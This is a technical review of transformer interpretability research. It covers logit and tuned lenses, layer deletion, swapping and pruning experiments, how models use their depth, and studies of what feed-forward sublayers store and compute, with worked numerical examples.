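### Reading a prediction from every layer

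A generative model normally converts only its final vectors into predictions. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show what this assumes. Let $h_\ell$ be the vector that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_m$ the update that layer $m$ adds. The model's actual scores are

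$$\text{Norm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{m=\ell}^{L} F_m(h_m)\Big]\, W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every vocabulary item a score. The lens sets all the remaining updates to zero:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

The text *Mary pushed John because he took her* should continue with "seat". In a hypothetical model with two-dimensional vectors, a three-word vocabulary and no normalization, a word's score is the dot product of the vector at "her" with that word's vector, which is $(1,0)$ for "seat", $(0,1)$ for "own" and $(-1,0)$ for "the".

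| What the lens reads | Vector | "seat" | "own" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 as it is | $(-1, 0)$ | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Layer 4 plus the average later update | $(2, 0.5)$ | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Final layer | $(3, 1)$ | 88% | 12% | under 1% |

In this example, the later layers add about $(3, 0.5)$ whatever the text is. A typical vector after layer 4 might be $(-3, 0)$, so $(-1, 0)$ already favours "seat" more than usual. The plain lens doesn't show this because it leaves out what the later layers add.

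Real models have this problem and two more. A few coordinates with very high variance appear at certain layers and can dominate the scores. The directions that carry information also change with depth, so the output matrix decodes vectors from lower layers incorrectly. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the plain lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

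The plain lens is also biased towards certain words. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predicted probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages at GPT-Neo's final layer. In most layers, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens corrects each layer with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$:

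$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the lens match the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. Using this target instead of the correct next word makes the lens less likely to learn the task by itself, as a probe can. The trained lens had lower bias and perplexity than the plain lens, and its predictions improved smoothly with depth. Directions that strongly affected the lens also tended to strongly affect the model's output when the researchers removed them.

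Neither lens shows everything a layer contains. As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and the information they rely on may not appear as a top token.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B (*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, 2025). After Pythia's first layer, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent at the final layer. About 80 percent of these early predictions changed before the final layer. They describe this as guessing first and refining later.

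However, a tuned lens would produce common words even if the model made no guess. When a vector contains little about the next token, the lens best matches the final prediction by outputting the average distribution, in which words like "the" rank highest. The early layers therefore have little usable context, but they may not be proposing common words. The lens's default could also explain the study's finding that function words reach the top ranks earlier than nouns and verbs. If "the" is the default, it is correct from the first layer whenever the final prediction is "the", so the finding isn't evidence that syntax comes before meaning.

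One of the study's experiments doesn't depend on the lens. Gupta and colleagues took a vector from a run in which Pythia was judging the sentiment of a text and patched it into a run in which the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they patched an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched a late one. The upper layers were thus choosing among options that lower layers had already narrowed down.

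### Deleting and swapping single layers

Deleting a layer tests whether a model needs it, and swapping two layers tests whether their order matters. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran both tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, using a million tokens of text and no retraining. They deleted a layer by setting its update to zero, so that the vectors passed unchanged to the next layer. They swapped two neighbouring layers by running layer $\ell + 1$ before layer $\ell$.

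The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and those with more layers were more robust. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let a model work partly like a group of shallow networks that vote on the answer. Losing one member then does little harm. They combined these results with other measurements, including some from Microsoft's Phi models, into a proposal of four stages:

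| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | The first layer is essential, and early heads attend more to the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information from context | Earlier probing and patching studies find most of their effects here |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn that information into candidate tokens | Feed-forward neurons that promote particular tokens become common around the midpoint |
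| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The researchers say that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averages over many tokens may hide different paths for different kinds of token. The boundary between the second and third stages needs particular caution. Part of the evidence for it is that the first half of the model makes little progress towards a prediction, but the researchers measured this with the plain logit lens, which is often inaccurate for lower layers. The neuron counts and deletion results don't have this problem.

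### Reordering the middle layers

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, disturbed many layers at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-large, which has 24. They always kept some layers at the bottom and top in place. They ran the middle layers in these ways, listed roughly from most to least harmful:

1. Replace every middle layer with a copy of the central one.
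2. Skip the middle layers.
3. Run them all on the same input, in parallel, and average the results.
4. Run them in reverse order.
5. Run them in random order, or run them in parallel and feed the average back in several times.

All of these changes except the first lowered performance gradually as they affected more layers. The middle layers can therefore use each other's outputs even in the wrong order. But they don't all do the same thing, since replacing them with copies of one layer was worse than leaving them out. Performance usually dropped first on math word problems (GSM8K) and science exam questions (ARC). In an example that Sun and colleagues examined, the model's mistake was in the arithmetic.

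BERT's results are harder to interpret because the standard evaluation fine-tunes the model first, which lets it adapt to the new arrangement. The researchers therefore also tested a frozen version with only a new output layer.

Middle layers are interchangeable only to a limited extent. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that swapping single layers that were not close to the input did little harm, but swapping blocks of eight middle layers reduced an ordinary model's performance to the level of random guessing. Such swaps did less harm to models that had gained layers in stages during training, so the effect of reordering layers depends on training as well as architecture.

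Whether two layers are interchangeable also depends on the test. *No Free Swap* (2026) distinguishes replacing one layer with another from exchanging their positions. An exchange usually does less harm, but both layers still run, so a harmless exchange doesn't show that either is redundant. The gap between the tests was largest in deep, well-trained models that use rotary position embeddings, as most current open models do.

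*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) ran layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3 8B twice and improved its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Unlike Sun and colleagues' experiment, this one repeated a sequence of five different layers and left the others in place. The block was the best of many tested, so some of the gain may come from selection. Repeating or skipping a block that crossed layer 6 destroyed accuracy, while skipping layers after layer 25 of 36 did little harm.

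### Removing the deep layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of $n$ layers that changes a text's final token least. They measured the angle between the vector $x^{(\ell)}$ that enters the block and the vector that leaves it:

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos \left( \frac{x^{(\ell)} \cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\|x^{(\ell)}\|\, \|x^{(\ell+n)}\|} \right)$$

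They averaged $d$ over many texts, deleted the block with the smallest average, and connected the layers on either side. They then repaired the model with a small amount of fine-tuning on ordinary text. The deleted blocks were usually deep in the network but did not include the last layer.

Accuracy on MMLU stayed almost level as more layers were removed, then fell suddenly to chance. This happened after about 45 to 55 percent of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in Qwen models. Next-token prediction got slightly worse from the start, and in repaired models it showed no sudden change. A multiple-choice test can therefore miss damage to the model's ability to predict the next token, the task it was originally trained on.

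Performance fell sooner on other tests. Llama 2 70B's scores on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense completions, began to drop with any pruning. But its performance on MMLU held up even when it had to write out its reasoning. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store knowledge and the deep ones are more important for reasoning.

That interpretation depends on which tests count as reasoning. Sun and colleagues grouped HellaSwag with the more robust "semantic" tasks, while Gromov and colleagues treat it as a reasoning task that fails early. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B needed more of its layers for mathematics than for HellaSwag. Mathematics is consistently vulnerable, but the evidence on commonsense questions is mixed.

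*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing a single layer at certain depths in Qwen and Llama models badly damaged GSM8K and programming scores, while news summaries mostly remained good. Scores on simple arithmetic fell even when the model didn't have to write anything, so the problem wasn't only in producing long answers. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found that, in long answers, pruned reasoning models often got stuck in loops, repeatedly rechecking the same wrong options.

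Ranking layers by deleting them one at a time is also risky because, as with heads, the harm from removing two sets of layers together generally differs from the sum of the separate harms. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) attributes this to later layers receiving altered inputs. The best layers to remove also depend on how the model is repaired afterwards. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 53,000 pruned models from four families, covering every possible selection of layer groups. Without repair, the best groups to remove were spread out. When a linear map replaced the missing layers, the best choice was one continuous block, because the map could compensate for the interactions between neighbouring layers.

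Studies may disagree about the upper layers because an upper layer can be easy to replace and still be necessary in the original model. Gromov and colleagues could remove the deepest layers except the last, but only if they repaired the model afterwards. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing layers from the end raised perplexity to 62 in a Mistral model and 2,467 in a Qwen model.

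### Does more depth bring new computation?

Deeper models usually perform better, but they might use the extra layers either for longer chains of reasoning or for smaller steps in the same computation. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for evidence of both, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer and measured how much the update of a later layer $l$ changed:

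$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

The bars mark vectors from the run with the skipped layer. A value of 0 means that the skip did not change layer $l$'s update, and a value of 1 means that it changed the update by as much as the update's own length.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later layers. Skipping one in the second half affected them much less, although it still changed the current prediction. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens, skipping those in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers near the top. The upper layers therefore mostly adjust the prediction for the current token, and later tokens make little use of their output. With the plain logit lens, predictions started to converge at about the same depth. The agreement between the two methods makes a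 real change near the midpoint more plausible than Lad and colleagues' lens results alone do.

Csordás and colleagues found that models did not rely more on their upper layers as questions needed more facts or mathematics problems became harder. Such a shift would be expected if harder problems required longer chains of steps. The researchers also trained linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers.

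This is weaker evidence against new computation than against wasted depth. A linear map can predict most of a vector and still miss a small part that is essential for a difficult problem. The samples were also small, with ten GSM8K problems for the main measurements and 20 examples per difficulty level. Transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on mathematics did use more depth for later steps, so the architecture allows this.

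Studies of newer models mostly agree on what the different layers do. *POP* (2026) found that the deep layers are essential when a model generates tokens but largely redundant when it processes the prompt. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) skipped layers in Qwen3 models and also found that the middle layers influence later computation more than the outer ones do. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It found that all of them underused their depth, but notes that its measures, including the logit lens, need further validation.

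*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests that extra layers could help without doing anything new, by averaging out errors. If $n$ layers make similar estimates with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, their average has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The study finds that the part of a model's loss that depends on depth is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so doubling the layers would roughly halve it. This fits the averaging explanation but doesn't prove it, since the same curve could have another cause.

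### Stages instead of syntax and semantics

Few of these experiments measured grammar, so they can't overturn the probing evidence that surface information fades with depth or that distant grammatical relations take several layers to resolve. They are evidence against calling the upper layers of a generative model its semantic part, because middle layers give better features for comparing the meanings of texts, while upper layers increasingly prepare to output a particular next token.

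*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) similarly divides layers into those that form abstract concepts, those that reason and those that put the result into words. It cites evidence that when models write in languages other than English, the logit lens first shows English-like words, and shows the target language only in the last few layers. This is consistent with models turning meaning into words late, but they may not compute with the words that the lens shows in the middle layers.

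The depths of such stages also vary between models. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) studied mathematical word problems in Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B. All three models extracted the structure of the problem, selected the operations, matched the numbers to them, and then computed the answer, in that order. The first step ended about a quarter of the way up the layers in Llama and Gemma but almost halfway up in Qwen. The final computation began at the midpoint in Llama and about three-quarters of the way up in the other two. At 60 percent depth, Llama was already computing the answer while Gemma and Qwen were still selecting operations.

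## Why the feed-forward sublayers were studied so little

Deleting or swapping a whole layer affects its attention and feed-forward sublayers together, so those experiments reveal little about either one alone. In their related work section, Geva and colleagues complained that transformer research had concentrated on what attention does and how lower layers differ from upper ones, citing Voita, Clark, Vig and Belinkov for attention, and Tenney and Jawahar for layers. They listed three papers that had pointed to the importance of feed-forward sublayers, but still considered the sublayers' role under-explored.

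The complaint that researchers neglected feed-forward sublayers was largely justified. They did so mostly for practical reasons, since feed-forward activations are hard to interpret and the usual methods couldn't separate feed-forward sublayers from attention sublayers.

### What two surveys covered

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of BERT, so it is a good check on the complaint that feed-forward sublayers were studied too little. Its section on where BERT keeps linguistic knowledge has three parts, on embeddings, attention heads and layers, and none is specifically about feed-forward sublayers. The part on heads is long enough to need subsections on linguistic functions and special tokens.

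The survey has no section on the feed-forward sublayer and mentions it only in passing. It does so when describing the architecture, when citing a study that reordered sublayers, and when suggesting that heads in the same layer may look alike because one feed-forward network processes their combined output.

Rogers and colleagues discuss factual knowledge, such as how BERT fills the gap in "Cats like to chase ___". For some kinds of fact, BERT is competitive with systems that rely on a knowledge base. But the paper's section on where knowledge is located covers linguistic knowledge and doesn't address which part of the network supplies the facts.

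Some researchers had already studied the feed-forward sublayers. Prasanna and colleagues, including two of the survey's three authors, had pruned them from BERT along with the attention heads.

An older survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* by Belinkov and Glass (2018), was published too early to test the complaint, because most studies of BERT's heads and layers date from 2019 or later. It cites analyses of recurrent and convolutional networks. Rogers and colleagues cite it for the warning that attention visualizations usually support only qualitative analysis, often of hand-picked examples.

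### Why attention was easier to read

According to Rogers and colleagues, attention appealed to researchers partly because of the idea that an attention weight "has a clear meaning", a phrase they quote from Clark and colleagues. Each weight belongs to a pair of words. If every word in *Mary pushed John because he took her seat* is one token, a head produces 8 × 8 = 64 weights, which researchers can compare directly with the links in a treebank.

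A feed-forward sublayer in BERT-base produces 3,072 activations for each word, or 24,576 for the sentence, and none of them relates one word to another. Knowing that a neuron has an activation of 2.3 at "seat" isn't enough to tell what it responds to. To find out, one has to collect many texts that strongly activate the neuron and look for something they share. BERT-base has 36,864 of these neurons, compared with 144 attention heads. Geva and colleagues had human annotators do this for 160 of the 65,536 neurons in their model.

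Attention also suited the linguistic questions researchers were studying at the time, because dependency relations and coreference are links between words. The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions showed that attention maps were harder to interpret than they looked, but the maps gave researchers an obvious place to start.

### Crediting a gain to a sublayer

Studies of layers didn't depend on attention maps, so they could have told researchers more about feed-forward sublayers. The obstacle was the place where probes take their input. Suppose a probe becomes more accurate between layers 5 and 6. Leaving out normalization, the vector that leaves layer 6 is

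$$x' = x + \underbrace{\sum_h \text{head}_h(x)}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{\text{FF}\Big(x + \sum_h \text{head}_h(x)\Big)}_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $x$ is the vector that leaves layer 5. The probe receives only the total, $x'$. If a linear probe's score for "direct object" rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the heads may have added 0.8 and the feed-forward sublayer nothing, or the other way round. The heads may also have added 1.5 and the feed-forward sublayer −0.7. Negative contributions are a realistic possibility, since Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, which may serve to delete information.

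It helps to also save the vector between the attention and feed-forward sublayers. Geva and colleagues did this when they compared the model's top prediction just before and just after each feed-forward sublayer. But the feed-forward sublayer takes the heads' output as part of its input, so it is still unclear which to credit whenever the two work together.

A small example shows the problem. Let the first coordinate of a verb's vector, $a$, be 1 if the verb is plural and 0 if it is singular. A head brings in a second coordinate, $b$, which encodes the number of the subject in the same way. Two feed-forward neurons then compute

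$$\text{ReLU}(a - b) + \text{ReLU}(b - a)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if verb and subject disagree and 0 if they agree, and the sublayer writes it to a third coordinate. A linear probe has to detect disagreement, and all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common.

| Vector the probe receives | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before the layer | 50% |
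| After attention | 75% |
| After attention and feed-forward | 100% |
| After the layer, with attention removed | 50% |
| After the layer, with feed-forward removed | 75% |

Each sublayer adds 25 points when measured step by step, but removing attention takes away 50 points and removing the feed-forward sublayer takes away 25. Both calculations are correct, so researchers have to define "contribution" even when they study the sublayers separately.

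The problem grows with depth. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the residual stream's dimensions by 100 to 1. One can't recover each neuron's contribution from the residual stream vector alone.

Some researchers, including Dalvi, Durrani and their colleagues, did study individual neurons before 2020. According to Geva and colleagues, this work looked at what neurons capture regardless of the model's architecture or the neurons' position in it. Position matters because "neuron" can also mean one coordinate of the vector that leaves a layer. Such a coordinate sums contributions from both sublayers. It also has no special status, because one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust the matrices that use it, and get the same predictions (leaving out normalization). The units inside a feed-forward sublayer are different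 because the activation function applies to each of them separately.

### Early evidence that these sublayers matter

Vaswani and colleagues compared feed-forward sublayers to attention in an appendix to an early version of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, as Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*. With softmax in place of ReLU, a sublayer's two matrices act as the keys and values of an attention head.

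Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) built a model on this idea in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*. They removed the feed-forward sublayers and gave every head $N$ extra pairs of keys and values, which they called persistent vectors. These are learned in training and stay the same for every text. With $m_n$ for the extra values, a head's output before its output matrix is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j + \sum_{n=1}^{N} b_{in}\, m_n, \qquad \sum_j a_{ij} + \sum_{n=1}^{N} b_{in} = 1$$

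so the words of the text and the persistent vectors compete for the same attention. On enwik8, a test of predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, their large model matched a transformer with feed-forward sublayers at 0.98 bits per character. It had 114 million parameters instead of 209 million. On a similar test, text8, it was slightly worse, at 1.08 bits against 1.07.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that their model performed poorly with no persistent vectors, which makes it a transformer without feed-forward sublayers. They take this as evidence that feed-forward sublayers are important. But that model had only 38 million parameters, a third of the original number, and any model might do worse after such a large cut. A fairer test would have given the missing parameters to the attention sublayers.

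The successful replacement is more informative because it suggests that a transformer benefits from a large store of fixed vectors but doesn't need to keep them in a separate sublayer. Geva and colleagues object that the experiment shows little about what feed-forward sublayers do in a standard transformer.

In *Improving Transformer Models by Reordering their Sublayers* (2019), Press, Smith and Levy trained 20 language models from scratch, each with 16 attention and 16 feed-forward sublayers in random order. Their perplexity ranged from 18.19 to 20.74, compared with an average of 18.65 for five standard models. Seven of the 20 did at least as well as that average. About half would do so if order made no difference, so most random orders are probably somewhat worse than the standard one.

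The better models tended to have more attention sublayers in the bottom half and more feed-forward sublayers in the top half. Press and colleagues used this to design a "sandwich" model, which starts with six attention sublayers, alternates the two types in the middle and ends with six feed-forward sublayers. Its test perplexity was 17.96, against an average of 18.63 for the standard order. The advantage held across five random seeds on the development set, and a similar model also did better on books. Reordering made no significant difference in translation. Press and colleagues say they can't explain the gain, although it fits the later finding that attention heads in the upper layers are the safest to prune.

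Their most extreme model put all 16 attention sublayers first and all 16 feed-forward sublayers last. It reached a perplexity of 18.82, about the same as the standard models. The second half of this network holds two-thirds of the sublayer parameters but moves no information between tokens. A language model can therefore gather all its context first and then process each token separately. It is unclear whether it needs all 16 feed-forward sublayers, because the experiment didn't include a version with fewer.

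Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) make a more theoretical argument in *Attention is Not All You Need*. They show that pure attention "loses rank doubly exponentially with depth". Rank is the number of independent directions among the tokens' vectors, and it falls because attention averages those vectors. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each gives itself a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25. After one layer the values are 0.25 and 0.75, and after two they are 0.375 and 0.625, so the difference halves with each layer. In a real network the decline can speed up, because similar vectors get similar attention weights.

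This is only weak evidence for feed-forward sublayers, because a real transformer also has residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' model without persistent vectors had 36 attention layers and no feed-forward sublayers, yet they describe its performance as decent. It couldn't have performed decently if all its vectors had become the same.

Feed-forward sublayers also don't reliably prevent tokens' vectors from becoming more similar as layers are added. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) examined transformers whose attention and feed-forward sublayers kept their random starting values. The covariance between different tokens' final vectors, a measure of their similarity, rose from 0.002 with 2 layers to 0.054 with 32.

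Of the three papers that Geva and colleagues cite for the importance of feed-forward sublayers, only the one by Press and colleagues tests them directly in language models. In *Rewiring the Transformer with Depth-Wise LSTMs*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) worked on translation and replaced the residual connections with an LSTM that runs from layer to layer. A 12-layer model with this change performed about as well as a 24-layer one with residual connections. They conclude that their design makes better use of each layer's nonlinearity, which is at most indirect evidence about the feed-forward sublayer.

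*Attention-based Neural Beamforming Layers for Multi-channel Speech Recognition* (Pulugundla, Gao and colleagues, 2021) is even further from the subject. It is about combining the signals from several microphones. The paper adds convolution to attention because attention is worse at capturing local information, and the resulting system made 3.8 percent fewer word errors than an earlier one. This shows that attention can benefit from another component, but it isn't evidence about feed-forward sublayers in language models, so the early evidence was even thinner than the three citations suggest.

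### How long the imbalance lasted

A year after Geva and colleagues' paper first appeared, Elhage and colleagues still left feed-forward sublayers out of most of their analysis, and called this "a major weakness of our work". Attention accounts for a third of a standard model's parameters, and they estimated that their methods could explain even less than that, because many heads interact with feed-forward sublayers. They thought the clearest way forward would be to find individual neurons with an understandable function, but they had had limited success with that.

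Feed-forward sublayers are hard to analyze partly because of their activation function. Once the attention weights are fixed, a model made only of attention is a chain of sums and matrix products, which one can multiply out into separate paths from input to output. A feed-forward sublayer can't be separated this way because its activation function is nonlinear. If two heads contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron's input, ReLU outputs 1, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

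Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 measure, which divides a vector exactly among the input tokens, stopped before the feed-forward sublayer because of the same difficulty. They later extended their attention maps to include this sublayer. Any such extension needs an additional rule for dividing a nonlinear function's output among its inputs, so the map depends partly on that rule.

The 2024 survey by Zheng and colleagues still left out feed-forward sublayers, but by then this was less a sign of neglect, because other researchers were studying them. Dong and colleagues cite eight earlier studies on how these sublayers store knowledge.

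### Training with one part frozen

A more direct way to separate the sublayers is to stop one of them from learning. Dong and colleagues did this in Llama-style transformers that they trained from scratch, with three variants:

- With frozen feed-forward sublayers, those sublayers keep their random starting values while attention learns normally.
- With frozen queries and keys, the matrices that determine the attention weights stay random, but the value matrices and everything else learn.
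- With fixed mixing, each head combines tokens in random proportions that are the same for every text.

In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 random pairs of symbols and has to give the partner of one symbol. In the memorization task, it has to learn 262,144 arbitrary pairs during training. Each pair takes 9 bits to store, so the number of pairs a model learns can be converted into bits per trainable parameter.

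| | Standard | Frozen feed-forward | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Memorization accuracy | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Bits stored per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

Finding something in the text thus required attention that responds to the text, but it didn't require trained feed-forward sublayers. Memorization dropped most when the feed-forward sublayers were frozen. This is partly because freezing them removes half of the trainable parameters, while freezing the queries and keys removes only 8 percent. But each remaining trainable parameter also stored only half as much as in the model with frozen queries and keys.

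Freezing the queries and keys lowered memorization by 31 points, so attention contributed too. Dong and colleagues conclude that the two sublayers work together. The standard model learned every pair and might have stored more if given more, so its advantage may be larger than the table shows.

The model with frozen queries and keys could still retrieve because its attention weights depend on the vectors that enter the layer, and training can change those vectors. Dong and colleagues found that such a model even formed an induction head. A model with fixed mixing can't form one, but it classified the sentiment of reviews slightly better than the standard model (92.6 against 90.6 percent). This agrees with the 2019 finding that equal attention weights are almost good enough for some classification tasks.

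Dong and colleagues' comparison on ordinary text leaves out the model with frozen feed-forward sublayers, so it can't show how much next-word prediction depends on what those sublayers learn. For the models they did compare, the logarithm of perplexity on Wikipedia was 2.78 for the standard model, 3.07 with frozen queries and keys, and 3.73 with fixed mixing. They call the second result surprisingly close to the first, but if the logarithms are natural, the perplexities are about 16 and 22.

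## What feed-forward sublayers were found to do

In a paper posted in December 2020 and published in 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a feed-forward sublayer works as a memory. It responds to patterns in the text so far and raises the scores of tokens that tend to follow them. Later studies extended the idea from patterns to facts, and most of the disagreement is about that extension.

### Three memories in numbers

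Geva and colleagues call row $k_u$ of the sublayer's first matrix a key, row $v_u$ of its second matrix a value, and the pair a memory. Unlike attention weights, the activations don't have to sum to 1, so any number of memories can be active at once.

As an example, consider an invented sublayer with three memories and the text *Mary pushed John because he took her*. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the residual stream has only three coordinates, which are the scores of "seat", "own" and "hand" as the next word. The vector at "her" is $(1, 1, 2)$, so "hand" has the highest score.

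| Pattern | Key | Dot product | Activation (ReLU) | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with a possessive | $(0, 0, 1)$ | 2 | 2 | $(2, 3, 0)$ | $(4, 6, 0)$ |
| Someone takes something | $(1, 2, -1)$ | 1 | 1 | $(3, 0, 4)$ | $(3, 0, 4)$ |
| Ends with a year | $(1, 1, -2)$ | −2 | 0 | $(0, 1, 2)$ | $(0, 0, 0)$ |

The sublayer outputs the sum of the contributions, $(7, 6, 4)$, and the residual stream becomes $(8, 7, 6)$. The probability of "seat" rises from 21 to 67 percent, although no single value ranks "seat" first.

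### What activates a key

Geva and colleagues tested the proposal on a 16-layer generative model with 4,096 memories per layer, trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They sampled ten keys from each layer, 160 in all. For each key, they computed the activation on every prefix (the text up to a given word) of every training sentence and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated final word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

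The students found at least one pattern for every key, with an average of 3.6, and 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes matched at least one pattern. For one key in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes end in "press", including "It requires players to press" and "Groening told the press", so the key responds to the word's form in either sense. The prefixes for a key in layer 16 are all about television shows but share no obvious wording. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16.

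In another test, which needed no annotators, the researchers deleted the first, the last or a random token from the 50 prefixes that most strongly activated each of 1,600 keys. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones. This fits the annotators' labels, since removing the last word destroys a pattern such as "ends in *press*" but usually leaves the topic intact.

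The annotation was limited to one model and one annotator per key, and no control showed annotators the strongest prefixes for random vectors. A more serious problem is that annotators saw only the 25 strongest prefixes for each key. On new text, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's memories are active at a time. If the training text is similar, the average key is active on more than ten million prefixes. Even if the 25 strongest all end in "press", annotators may learn little from them about what the key does on the others.

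### What a value predicts

Geva and colleagues interpreted each value by multiplying it by the model's output matrix, which produces a ranking of the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same with a whole hidden state. They then checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed the prefix that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose to 3.5 percent in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004 percent for a random choice.

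The random baseline is low because it treats all of the roughly 270,000 vocabulary items as equally likely. "The" makes up around 5 percent of ordinary English text, so always guessing "the" might well beat 3.5 percent. The rise from zero is more informative than the 3.5 percent figure, and so are the values with the most confident predictions. Of the 100 values that gave their top token the highest probability, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and for 46 the top token followed at least one of the corresponding key's 50 strongest prefixes. In one of the best matches, a value in layer 15 has the top token "part", which follows 92 percent of its key's 50 strongest prefixes, including one that ends "owing in large".

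The values in the lower layers may still predict something, despite the lack of agreement there. Geva and colleagues suggested that these layers may use a different space, and the tuned lens later showed that the output matrix often decodes lower-layer vectors wrongly.

### From memories to a prediction

As in the invented example, the top token of a real sublayer's output is usually not the top token of any single memory's value. Geva and colleagues tested 4,000 new prefixes and found that this was true in at least 68 percent of cases in every layer. When the output did share its top token with a memory, the token was often a very common word such as "the" or "of" (60 percent of cases) or the prefix had fewer than five tokens (43 percent). Single memories may therefore be enough for frequent, easy patterns.

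The model then adds the sublayer's output to the residual stream, and the leading token usually stays the same. When it changes, the new leading token is rarely the one the sublayer's output ranked highest. More often it is a third token, a compromise between the two. Even the last sublayer sometimes makes large changes. In 100 cases where it changed the leading token, 34 changes were to a related word, such as "later" to "earlier", and 66 were to an unrelated one, such as "people" to "same". Geva and colleagues guessed that the sublayer might work by ruling out the leading candidate.

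### The same gradient as in BERT?

Geva and colleagues say that the shift from shallow to semantic patterns supports the findings of the layer studies, including the one by Jawahar and colleagues on BERT. The agreement is notable because the models and methods differ. Examining the keys also reveals what feed-forward sublayers in particular respond to, which probing whole layers can't reveal.

However, the keys can't explain the shift, because the vectors they respond to already contain the output of attention and of all the layers below. If the vectors in the lower layers contain mostly the current word, the keys there will show shallow patterns even if the feed-forward sublayers could do more with richer input. Attention may therefore cause much of the shift seen in the keys.

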